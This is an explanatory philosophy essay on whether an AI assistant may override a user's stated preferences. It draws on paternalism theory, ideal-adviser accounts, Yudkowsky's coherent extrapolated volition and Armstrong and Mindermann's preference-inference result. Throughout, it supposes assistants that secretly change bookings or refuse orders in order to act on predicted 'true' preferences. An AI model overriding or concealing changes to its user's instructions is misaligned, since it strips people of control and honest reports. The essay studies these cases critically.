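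A critic can say that the comparison with countries assumes what it needs to prove. People may object to foreign rule because foreign rulers have often been selfish or incompetent, and may dislike meddling husbands and assistants for similar reasons. If so, the sense that Ruth has a complaint about a changed booking is a good rule of thumb learned from unreliable meddlers, and it should fade once a meddler is reliable. This is hard to rule out. Still, many people would feel the complaint even after a perfect evening, knowing that the meddler was neither selfish nor wrong, and the critic has to dismiss that reaction as a habit.

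### Deciding what you want

The third premise comes from the Harvard philosopher Richard Moran. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he distinguishes two kinds of question people can ask about their own minds. They answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something that was already there. A deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", requires them to decide by considering the reasons for and against, not evidence about themselves.

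When Ruth works out what she wants to do on Friday, she thinks about the restaurant, her friend and the sort of evening she would like, rather than counting her last six bookings. If the assistant then tells her that she is 98.5% likely to prefer somewhere quiet, that may be worth considering, but it doesn't show that she was mistaken about her decision. Similarly, a man's long record of lateness is a good reason to doubt that he will arrive at eight, but it can't show that he never promised to.

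This supports the argument better for orders than for everything a person says about their wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) classes Moran among the agentialists, who hold that people have special authority about some of their attitudes because they are responsible for them. Many agentialists restrict the claim to attitudes that involve a commitment, such as beliefs and intentions. Enjoying noise is different, because Ruth can decide to go somewhere lively but can't decide to have a good time there.

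The philosopher Victoria McGeer extends the idea to ordinary wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGeer thinks that someone who says "I want to go to the beach" takes on a commitment to act accordingly, and that people are good at predicting themselves partly because they can make their predictions come true. Ruth can make good on a prediction that she will go out to lively places more often, but whether she likes them still depends on her hearing.

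The same sentence can therefore deserve different treatment on different occasions. If the assistant asks Ruth whether she likes lively restaurants so that it can improve its suggestions, her answer mostly describes her tastes, and her bookings might well be more accurate. If she says the same thing when it asks what to book, she has given an instruction. Agentialists must also explain how being responsible for an attitude gives someone knowledge of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their main burden. The argument about Ruth's booking doesn't need that explanation, because it requires her to have made a decision, not to know herself especially well.

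### Keeping the options open

Perhaps Ruth asked for a lively restaurant on a whim. The British economist Robert Sugden would defend her anyway. Economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is awkward if those preferences shift from day to day or contradict each other. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden rejects the idea that each person has an inner rational agent whose true preferences an expert could recover. He proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead. On this view, it is good for Ruth to be able to get a lively table or a quiet one, whichever she turns out to want, without having to be consistent or explain herself.

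If an assistant always predicted Ruth's choice correctly and showed her only that restaurant, it would serve her perfectly by the usual standard, but she would be worse off by Sugden's because she could no longer get anything else. Sugden's standard therefore covers interference that a rule against disobeying orders would not, such as leaving the lively restaurants off her list.

People don't always want more options. Ruth may have asked for a list of three because she doesn't want to read about three hundred. Sugden's standard can allow the short list if she can easily ask to see the rest. The standard is harder to apply to a gambler who asks a casino to bar him. Being able to bar himself is a valuable opportunity, but using it takes away others that he will want later.

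### Can accuracy give a machine authority?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that seems to favour the model. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one party normally has legitimate authority over another if following its directives would help the other act better on the reasons they already have than relying on their own judgement would. Authority can therefore vary from person to person. A government agency may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the agency does.

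By this test, an accurate assistant could have authority over some of Ruth's choices. If she is in an unfamiliar airport and the assistant has better information about it, she will probably catch her connection more often by following its instructions. Its authority over her choice of restaurant is harder to justify, because the test counts all of her reasons, including her friend's birthday. An assistant that predicts her taste extremely well may still not help her act on the reasons she has that night.

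Raz also made an exception for matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most people would include the choice of a husband or wife, even if a model could predict happy marriages better than the couple could. Unlike Feinberg's sovereignty, Raz's exception has to be weighed against what is at stake. If Ruth picks a bad restaurant, she has one dull evening, so deciding for herself only has to matter a little to outweigh that. A wrong dose of heart medicine could kill her, and few people would mind not choosing the dose themselves.

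This limits the claim that her word is final, but less than it seems to. Even when Ruth ought, by Raz's test, to do as the assistant tells her, it does not follow that the assistant may act against her order if she refuses. A patient can have every reason to follow a doctor's instructions and still be the one who decides whether to take the pill. An assistant that secretly changes a booking doesn't give her a directive to follow at all. Raz's argument is strongest where Ruth wants a result and doesn't care how she gets it, and in those cases she will often be happy to let the assistant choose.

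### When her words are not her decision

The view that a person's word is final needs some exceptions, and Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism gives it a way to make them. A soft paternalist will interfere with a person's dangerous choice only if it isn't voluntary enough, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also interfere with a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. Someone who thinks Ruth's word is final has to reject hard paternalism, but can accept soft paternalism because it protects her decisions from ignorance, confusion and other people's pressure.

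A slip of the tongue is the easiest case. If Ruth says "Thursday" when she means Friday, correcting her words carries out her decision. The assistant should still check with her if it can, since she knows at once whether she misspoke. The model in the previous section also classed her order as a mistake, but as one about her own taste, which she can't confirm in the same way. If she sees the correction and says she meant what she said, it was not a slip.

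False beliefs are harder because the person has decided. Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If nobody has time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. Suppose Ruth, who has a nut allergy, asks her AI assistant to book a table at a restaurant without knowing that it now cooks everything in peanut oil. The assistant should tell her before booking. If she understands the risk and still wants to go, perhaps to sit with a friend and eat nothing, only a hard paternalist would refuse.

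Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when an assistant can't pass on what it knows, always asking the user can give a worse result, even if the user never makes a mistake. In their example, the user knows which of two operating systems their computer runs, and the assistant knows which system a piece of code was written for. The wrong code can crash the older system but does little harm on the newer one. If the assistant always asks, a user with the older system has to reject all code, including code that would have worked, because they can't tell which kind it is. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs code for the older system without asking and asks only about code for the newer one, the average payoff rises to 1.75.

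The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, because the user can then make every decision without making the outcome worse. But Garber and colleagues found that telling the user only part of it can backfire, in some cases making the best assistant defer less. Ruth's assistant can tell her everything relevant in one sentence about peanut oil. A finding from thousands of her emails would be harder to convey, which would make it more tempting to act without telling her.

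Almost everyone would make an exception for children. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to show a toddler a big red off switch in an autonomous car driving them to preschool. Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and Feinberg thought the capacity for voluntary choice develops gradually, so a fifteen-year-old's word should count for more than a toddler's. But the authority a child lacks normally belongs to the parents, not to whoever predicts the child best, so a car company wouldn't gain it by having an excellent model of toddlers.

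Addiction is the hardest case for this position. Suppose a man who is trying to stop drinking tells his assistant to order a bottle of whisky, and the model correctly predicts that he will regret it. Predictable regret can't be enough to make the order involuntary, because people freely do things they will predictably regret. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and demanded more of it when the harm was more serious or harder to reverse. If the man is drunk, the assistant can reasonably wait until he is sober and ask again. If he is sober, understands what he is doing and still wants the bottle, refusing is hard paternalism.

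A choice shouldn't count as involuntary just because it conflicts with the model, since the model would then have the final say again. The evidence that something has impaired the man's choice has to come from elsewhere, such as slurred messages or signs of withdrawal. An unusual order can be a reason to check for such evidence, but it can't replace it.

Moran discusses a similar conflict through Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler would be unrealistic to ignore his record, but if he treats it as settling what he will do tonight, he evades responsibility for the decision. An assistant can remind the drinker of his record without making the decision for him. The case is harder if he told the assistant last month never to order alcohol for him, whatever he said later. He may have given it permission to refuse, depending on what he understood and whether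 he can take the permission back. Both instructions are his, so the rule that a person's word is final doesn't settle which to follow.

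## The case for what the person would say after reflection

The man who is trying to stop drinking has given his assistant two conflicting instructions, one last month and one tonight. Some people would follow whichever one he would stand by if he were sober, knew what the whisky would do to him and had thought it over. On this view, his latest words and his record of buying whisky count only as evidence of this idealised preference, and a learned model is right only so far as it predicts that preference.

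The view is very plausible in simple cases. Ruth doesn't know about the band or her friend's bad news, so most people would say that she really wants the quiet place, even while she is asking for the lively one. It is harder to say in general how much to improve a person before asking what they want.

### Informed desires and "true" preferences

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in which the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. The facts come only from the science and public evidence available in the person's own time, and nobody tells the person what to value.

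Suppose Ruth avoids seafood because a bad prawn made her ill when she was seven. Her aversion is irrational in Brandt's sense if it would fade after she repeatedly reminded herself how rarely prawns make anyone ill. Otherwise it is rational, even if it seems silly to her friends.

The economist John Harsanyi applied a similar idea to all of a person's preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, mistakes included, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. The drinker may know every fact about alcohol and still not be in that state of mind tonight.

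### Advice from a better-informed self

Both accounts rely on what the improved person would want, which can give odd results. A Ruth who knew everything relevant would already know her friend's bad news, so she would have less need of a quiet table and might even choose the band. The actual Ruth doesn't know the news and needs the quiet table to hear it. Philosophers call this problem the conditional fallacy. We imagine changing someone to find out what is good for them, but the change itself alters what is good for them.

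*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes the version in Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) as designed to escape this problem. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill at choosing means to their ends. He calls the result A+. The test is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were about to be in A's actual condition and circumstances. A fully informed Ruth who imagined herself back in the ordinary Ruth's place would want her to choose the quiet table.

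Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would soon help. Even taking into account how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, does want clear fluids, and he perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

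According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. The adviser recognises these facts but doesn't make the fluids good for Lonnie by wishing for them. An assistant that can detect dehydration therefore doesn't have to simulate an all-knowing Lonnie. Railton's theory is about what is good for Lonnie, not about who may decide what he drinks.

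The theory relies on the goodwill of the adviser, your fully informed self. Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for you, which wouldn't show that hard work is good for you. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

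### Adding the wish to be a better person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to find a goal for a future superintelligent AI that didn't depend on its programmers listing every human value correctly. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

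For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes converge and agree, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as people wished it to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but not agree on the best pizza toppings. The proposal was therefore never meant to choose Ruth's dinner, but its account of one person's volition applies to her.

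That account can differ from Railton's. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred of Steve. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Railton's conditions improve Fred's knowledge and reasoning, but not his character. Fred-Plus might or might not support Fred's wish to be rid of the hatred. If Fred-Plus would still want Fred to want Steve dead, Steve's death would be good for Fred in Railton's non-moral sense. Railton accepts that his theory can have such repugnant results, and says the objection to cruel desires is that they are morally bad.

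In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky outlined how an AI could work out a person's volition. It would first build a model that predicts the person's decisions. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. The AI would then separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The model would now predict that the person leaves the bleach alone.

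The hard part is separating a person's values from their beliefs, since behaviour alone doesn't show which of them led to a choice. Mistakes in the original model also carry over to the idealised one. If Ruth's assistant has no feature for birthdays, its idealised model of her will include all the facts about the band but still give no weight to its being her friend's birthday.

### A good that the person could care about

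Suppose a model concludes that a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to give up restaurants and learn the oboe. But the oboe doesn't appeal to Ruth at all, however long she thinks about it and whatever she learns. It would be strange to insist that the oboe is good for her anyway. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins, 2019) quotes another paper from 1986, in which Railton called this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". He held that something is good for a person only if they would find it at least somewhat attractive when rational and aware of it.

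This doesn't require Ruth to accept every correct correction tonight. Railton expected that if people became vividly convinced that their informed selves would reject a desire, they would feel that this counted against acting on it. But the desire might remain, just as Lonnie can believe he is dehydrated and still crave milk.

The philosopher Connie Rosati wanted the ideal adviser to be more closely connected to the actual person. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her objection with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. The woman's ideal adviser needs empathy that she lacks to understand what this is like for her friends. The adviser may want her to be kinder, but she may not care. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version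 of them who loves chocolate wants them to.

*Internalism and the Good for a Person* (Rosati, 1996) argues that something is good for a person only if her improved self would care about it for her actual self's sake. The actual person, when she is calm and has the information ordinarily available to her, must also care about what her improved self would want. Ruth can therefore disagree with a correct verdict at first, but when she is calm and has that information, she must think her improved self's opinion matters.

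Norlin replies that it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their adviser wants. He also suggests limiting the adviser's knowledge to what the person is capable of knowing, a version he thinks Rosati might accept.

Hawkins applies the requirement only to goods that a person already has. She imagines Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, isn't happy doing it and sees no value in it. Writing is hard to believe to be intrinsically good for Samia now. Future goods are different, because people often can't see the value of something until they have changed. The best choice for someone may be one that she "does not recognize as good at all". So the assistant could be right about the quiet restaurant even if Ruth rejects it, provided she would respond well once she was there.

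Sarch (2011) argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for the requirement fail. Even if the requirement holds, it concerns what could be good for Ruth, not whom she would be willing to hear it from. The person who answers "no!" in Armstrong's scene may be objecting to hearing the conclusion from a machine rather than to the conclusion itself.

### Agreeing now, later or never

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. If the distance is short, the person would readily agree. Ruth, for example, changes her booking once she hears about the band. People who think her word is final would not object to this correction.

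At a medium distance, the person would accept the model's conclusion only after a lot of learning and argument, but would then find it obvious. Suppose Ruth is about to buy a cottage in the country. The model predicts that if she spent some winter weekends there and thought hard about how she likes to spend her evenings, she would see the purchase as a mistake, but today she would reject that prediction. If what she says now is final, the assistant may argue with her but not stop the purchase, whereas there is a case for stopping it if her reflective judgement has authority.

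If the person who has reflected is very different from the present person, the present person can't understand the conclusion at all. Suppose an enormously more intelligent Ruth wanted the present Ruth to spend her life on something that no living person could make sense of. The present Ruth couldn't tell whether this was wisdom or a malfunction.

Yudkowsky thought that people who want to help a friend should normally stay close to what the friend says they want, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky didn't apply this rule to a superhuman AI. He thought a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish but granted it when he insisted would be morally little better than a murderer.

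Yudkowsky also suggested that it should be easier for people's distant selves to prevent things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far wiser future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. By the end of the essay, he no longer considered this asymmetry a necessary part of his design.

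The suggestion makes sense for an assistant, since a warning or a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong purchase. But preventing one choice can amount to making another. If the assistant stops Ruth from buying the cottage until someone else buys it, it has kept her in the city.

### Comparing lives nobody has lived

To advise Ruth about the cottage, her ideal adviser has to know what her life would be like in the city and in the country. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel doubted that a single mind could know this about every life open to a person. Some lives are the way they are partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. An adviser who has already lived many other lives can't experience an Amish life the way someone who has never known anything else does. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the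 next and then recovers all the memories at once, it isn't clear why anyone should trust the judgement of such a strange mind.

Rosati raised the related objection that an adviser who could appreciate two very different lives might have no stable personality left with which to prefer one. People can compare licorice and peach ice cream because trying one doesn't change their tastes. But it takes a different sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others than to appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. Shemmer thinks the argument that Sobel and Rosati share succeeds against the usual form of Railton's theory. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an adviser who could appreciate both lives is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

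Yudkowsky replies, in his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, that the adviser doesn't have to live these lives. A model of Ruth's present values could judge predictions of how she would experience each one, without forgetting anything. He also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any.

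Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a perfect life might decide that its limited, actual self would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects this judgment comes from the human habit of weighing losses about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains. A model that compared Ruth's possible lives directly wouldn't treat her ordinary life as a loss.

This reply avoids the impossible adviser by using Ruth's present values to judge everything. That is reasonable for heroin, but less so for becoming a parent, which may change what someone values in ways they later welcome. Choosing between restaurants is much easier, because Ruth can try both kinds within a week without changing much as a person.

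### Which improved self?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that easy examples make idealisation look simpler than it is. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Once he learns this, he will stop caring about its happiness. Ruth's ignorance of the band is a similar mistake, and facts are enough to correct it.

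Facts don't settle conflicts between a person's values. For example, a drinker may want whisky and also want not to want it. Many people would side with the second desire because it is a preference about another preference, but Carlsmith asks why that should give it priority, since both are desires.

He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealised self has read everything, it has read this novel too, and may now care only about itself. It is then unclear whether that self has understood something he missed or been corrupted by the book. The order in which someone reads and experiences things could also affect what they end up wanting. Railton had suggested that many small changes in belief might add up to full information, but conceded that this assumes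 the order doesn't matter in the end, which he called "a big 'if'".

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right reflection procedure. The facts alone can't settle the choice, because they don't show whether a person judges better when calm or passionate. The person's own view of how to reflect may be inconsistent, or may exclude evidence they would later be glad to have. Asking their idealised self to choose is circular, and someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

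One reply is that different procedures may often give the same answer. Suppose a model simulates a thousand improved versions of Ruth, each of whom learned and reflected in a different order. If 990 of them would avoid the table by the band, the choice of procedure hardly matters. But if 540 would buy the cottage and 460 would not, there may be no single answer for the model to find. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". He wanted an early AI that found too much of it to leave the question open or shut itself down rather than guess.

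A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested improving a person in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Carlsmith thought deferring to the result would be reasonable in practice, but he denies that a person would be bound by their idealised selves even if those selves all agreed. When a friend was distressed at the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers, and the actual person decides whether to listen to them.

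### Checking a prediction about someone who doesn't exist

An assistant can check its prediction of Ruth's next booking, but not its prediction of what she would have booked if fully informed. It could also label an output a prediction of her idealised preference when it is something else. Yudkowsky jokes that a program could simulate replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of the plant's leaves and call the result Fred's volition.

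A subtler error could be very hard to detect, because the model can classify any protest from Ruth as something a better-informed Ruth wouldn't say. Isaiah Berlin described the political form of this danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), where rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore or oppress the actual people in the name of those selves. Yudkowsky likewise wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested.

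Short-distance predictions are easier to test. The assistant can predict that Ruth will change her mind when she hears about the band, then tell her and see whether she does. But success with single steps is only weak evidence that the assistant can predict a long chain of them. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a ten-step chain right about 90% of the time, but every step of a hundred-step chain only about 37% of the time.

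The assistant can also show its evidence. Shemmer considers someone about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Their informed self can justify its advice not to drink, because anyone can test the liquid. He then imagines someone who has tasted only chocolate ice cream. Their informed self recommends vanilla because it has tried both. Shemmer argues that nothing could justify this advice to the person, so the informed self couldn't reasonably give it. Yet most people would say that vanilla might well be better for them. He concludes that we must reject either this intuition or the theory.

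If a practical assistant's earlier guesses about Ruth's taste in ice cream were good, she has some reason to try the vanilla, and she can find out whether it was right with one spoonful. She can't test a change in her deepest values so easily. Even explaining the case for the change may interfere with the test because, as Railton noted, giving people the information and abilities they need to discover their interests may change those interests.

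Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the outcome an AI predicted. But people often recoil from real improvements. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have questioned abolition if it led to them. His general rule was not to trust anything until you have seen it work better than you do, but that rule is difficult to follow when nobody can see the right answer.

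An assistant can sometimes create some of the better conditions and ask the actual person. The drinker's assistant, for example, can ask him again once he is sober. He can then answer for himself, although he won't be perfectly informed and may still be wrong about what he would want on full reflection.

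## The case that there is no hidden preference to be right about

When the drinker's assistant asks him again in the morning, he may report a preference he had all along, or he may make up his mind as he answers. People who hold the last of the four views think the second happens far more often than it seems to. Correcting someone's report of what they want means claiming that they really want something else, and that claim can be right only if they already have a preference for it to match. On this view, people often have no such preference until somebody constructs it.

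Ruth has some preferences before anyone asks about them, such as not wanting to be poisoned, but she may not have had one about Friday's dinner. She likes to hear what people are saying and also likes some atmosphere, and she may never have ranked one above the other until she had to book. If so, the assistant's 98.5% estimate that she prefers quiet places describes a preference that didn't exist yet.

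### Working backwards from behaviour

The mathematical argument for this view comes from Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score and stands for what the person wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's intelligence, habits and biases. The result is a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

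p(R) = π

To find the reward R, a machine has to work backwards from the policy π, and any pair of planner and reward that produces π is a candidate. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the machine has a perfect description of π, so more data cannot help.

Suppose Ruth's friend Ben tells the waiter he doesn't want dessert. A slice of cake arrives anyway, and he eats it. Each row of the table explains both what he said and what he did.

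| What Ben wants | How he acts on it | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Sensibly, except that he is too polite to accept | Order it for him |
| No cake | Sensibly, except that he gives in when he sees it | Keep it away from him |
| To refuse when asked and eat when served | Perfectly | Let him refuse, then have it served |
| To accept when asked and leave it when served | Perfectly backwards, always doing what he wants least | Get him to accept, then remove it |
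| Nothing | By following two rules | Anything, since he doesn't care |

Most people would pick one of the first two rows. Explanations like the last three fit any behaviour, even though they look silly. The rational version gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner chooses the highest score. The backwards version puts a minus sign in front of every score, and its planner chooses the lowest. The version who wants nothing has every score set to zero and a planner that ignores the scores and outputs π.

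All five rows predict the same behaviour, so even if an assistant predicted Ben perfectly, that would not show which row was true.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

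Take the simplest pair that fits Ben. A program that produces this pair can also run the planner on the reward to get π, and a few more lines of code will then turn π into any of the silly explanations. So for each of them:

K(silly pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

Here c is the length of those few extra lines. The silly explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people has to specify how much of each price is error, while an account in which they want nothing can just list the prices. If Ben's behaviour took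 10,000 lines of code to reproduce, the rule-following explanation might take 10,005 and the sensible one 10,500.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their case doesn't depend on it, however. Reversing Ben's wants in whichever sensible explanation is correct, and having the planner reverse them back before it acts, leaves his behavior exactly the same and makes the program about one line longer. An assistant therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether Ben wants cake, as he seems to, or the exact opposite.

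Changing the programming language could make the sensible explanation of Ben the shortest, because program length depends on the language. For example, the language could have a single symbol for that explanation. But its designer would first have to decide which explanation was sensible.

### Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake

People judge each other's wants all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them, and they think a machine needs some too.

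Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it led Ruth's assistant to treat her order as a slip. If the assistant had assumed that people book out of habit but mean what they say, it would have treated her old bookings as the mistakes. Both assumptions fit her record. Every learned model that separates wants from mistakes contains a judgement like this, which comes from a designer or from the people whose data trained the model, and Ruth may not share it.

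Her own opinion of her mistakes doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values.

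*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that machines should treat people as resource-rational, meaning that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, and that this is a better assumption than noisy rationality. Someone who relies on habit, for example, may be saving the effort of planning. This assumption makes the backwards Ben very unlikely, since no sensible way of saving mental effort would lead a person to choose the worst option every time. It also gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer, so Ruth's considered order would count for more than a hurried tap on the top result.

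That may well be enough for a practical assistant. But it answers Armstrong and Mindermann by making the kind of assumption they said was necessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend it partly on normative grounds, as a forgiving standard that still treats people as rational.

The theorem also doesn't show that Ben has no particular preference. He might have one that his behaviour doesn't reveal, so the claim that people often have no hidden preference needs evidence about how people form preferences.

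### Purified preferences

Economists have a similar dispute about people whose choices conflict. Many treat the conflict as a sign of error and judge what is good for a person by what they would have chosen without it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes an inner rational agent, whose preferences would emerge if the person's psychology did not interfere. Sugden rejects the idea of such an agent.

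The argument begins with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money, and gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups left with either a mug or money, but the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It is hard to justify this gap, and also hard to say which group misjudged what the mug was worth to them.

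One method of purification closely resembles a learned model that overrules what people say. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers to a survey about medical risks contradict each other. Economists proposed fitting a psychological model to the answers, including how strongly the patient seems to distort probabilities and fear losses. The doctor would then remove these distortions from the model and act on the preferences that remain.

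Infante and colleagues object that the patient may never have made the mistake this procedure corrects. The patient answered as if a 1% risk were larger than it is, but if you had told them the risk was 1% and then asked what it was, they would have said 1%. The model describes their answers well without describing how they reasoned.

A thought experiment takes the objection further. At a cafeteria, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person with Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine a ranking of the two. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. He could instead adopt a fixed ranking to be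 consistent, but that ranking might be arbitrary, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

This is also a problem for the idealised preferences described in the previous section, because better information and more careful thought may leave Ruth with no more of a preference than she had before.

Some mistakes are clear enough. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and Infante and colleagues accept that these customers really prefer to pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer feels, but there is no such independent ranking for a mug or a slice of cake.

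Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), replying to Hausman in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that some inner self has already reasoned its way to them. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, but the economist must still choose among coherent sets, because valuing the mug at $3.12 throughout is as coherent as valuing it at $7.12.

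Infante and colleagues would let the doctor use the corrected figures, as long as no one claims they show what the patient truly wanted. They call this regularisation, which means tidying up data so that a model can use it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's assistant may keep a consistent ranking of restaurants because it needs something to search with, but it shouldn't present the ranking to her as a discovery about what she really prefers.

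### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The best-known evidence that people form preferences when asked comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet in each pair offered a likely but small win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The other offered a larger but less likely win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

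The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If choices and prices both reflect the same underlying preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

When students chose the safe bet over the long shot, they usually still put a higher price on the long shot, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that the two kinds of reversal would have been about equally common if students had a fixed preference and occasionally made mistakes in reporting it. Instead, the first kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the second 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent between the bets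 either, since they rated their preferences just as strong in the cases where they later reversed them.

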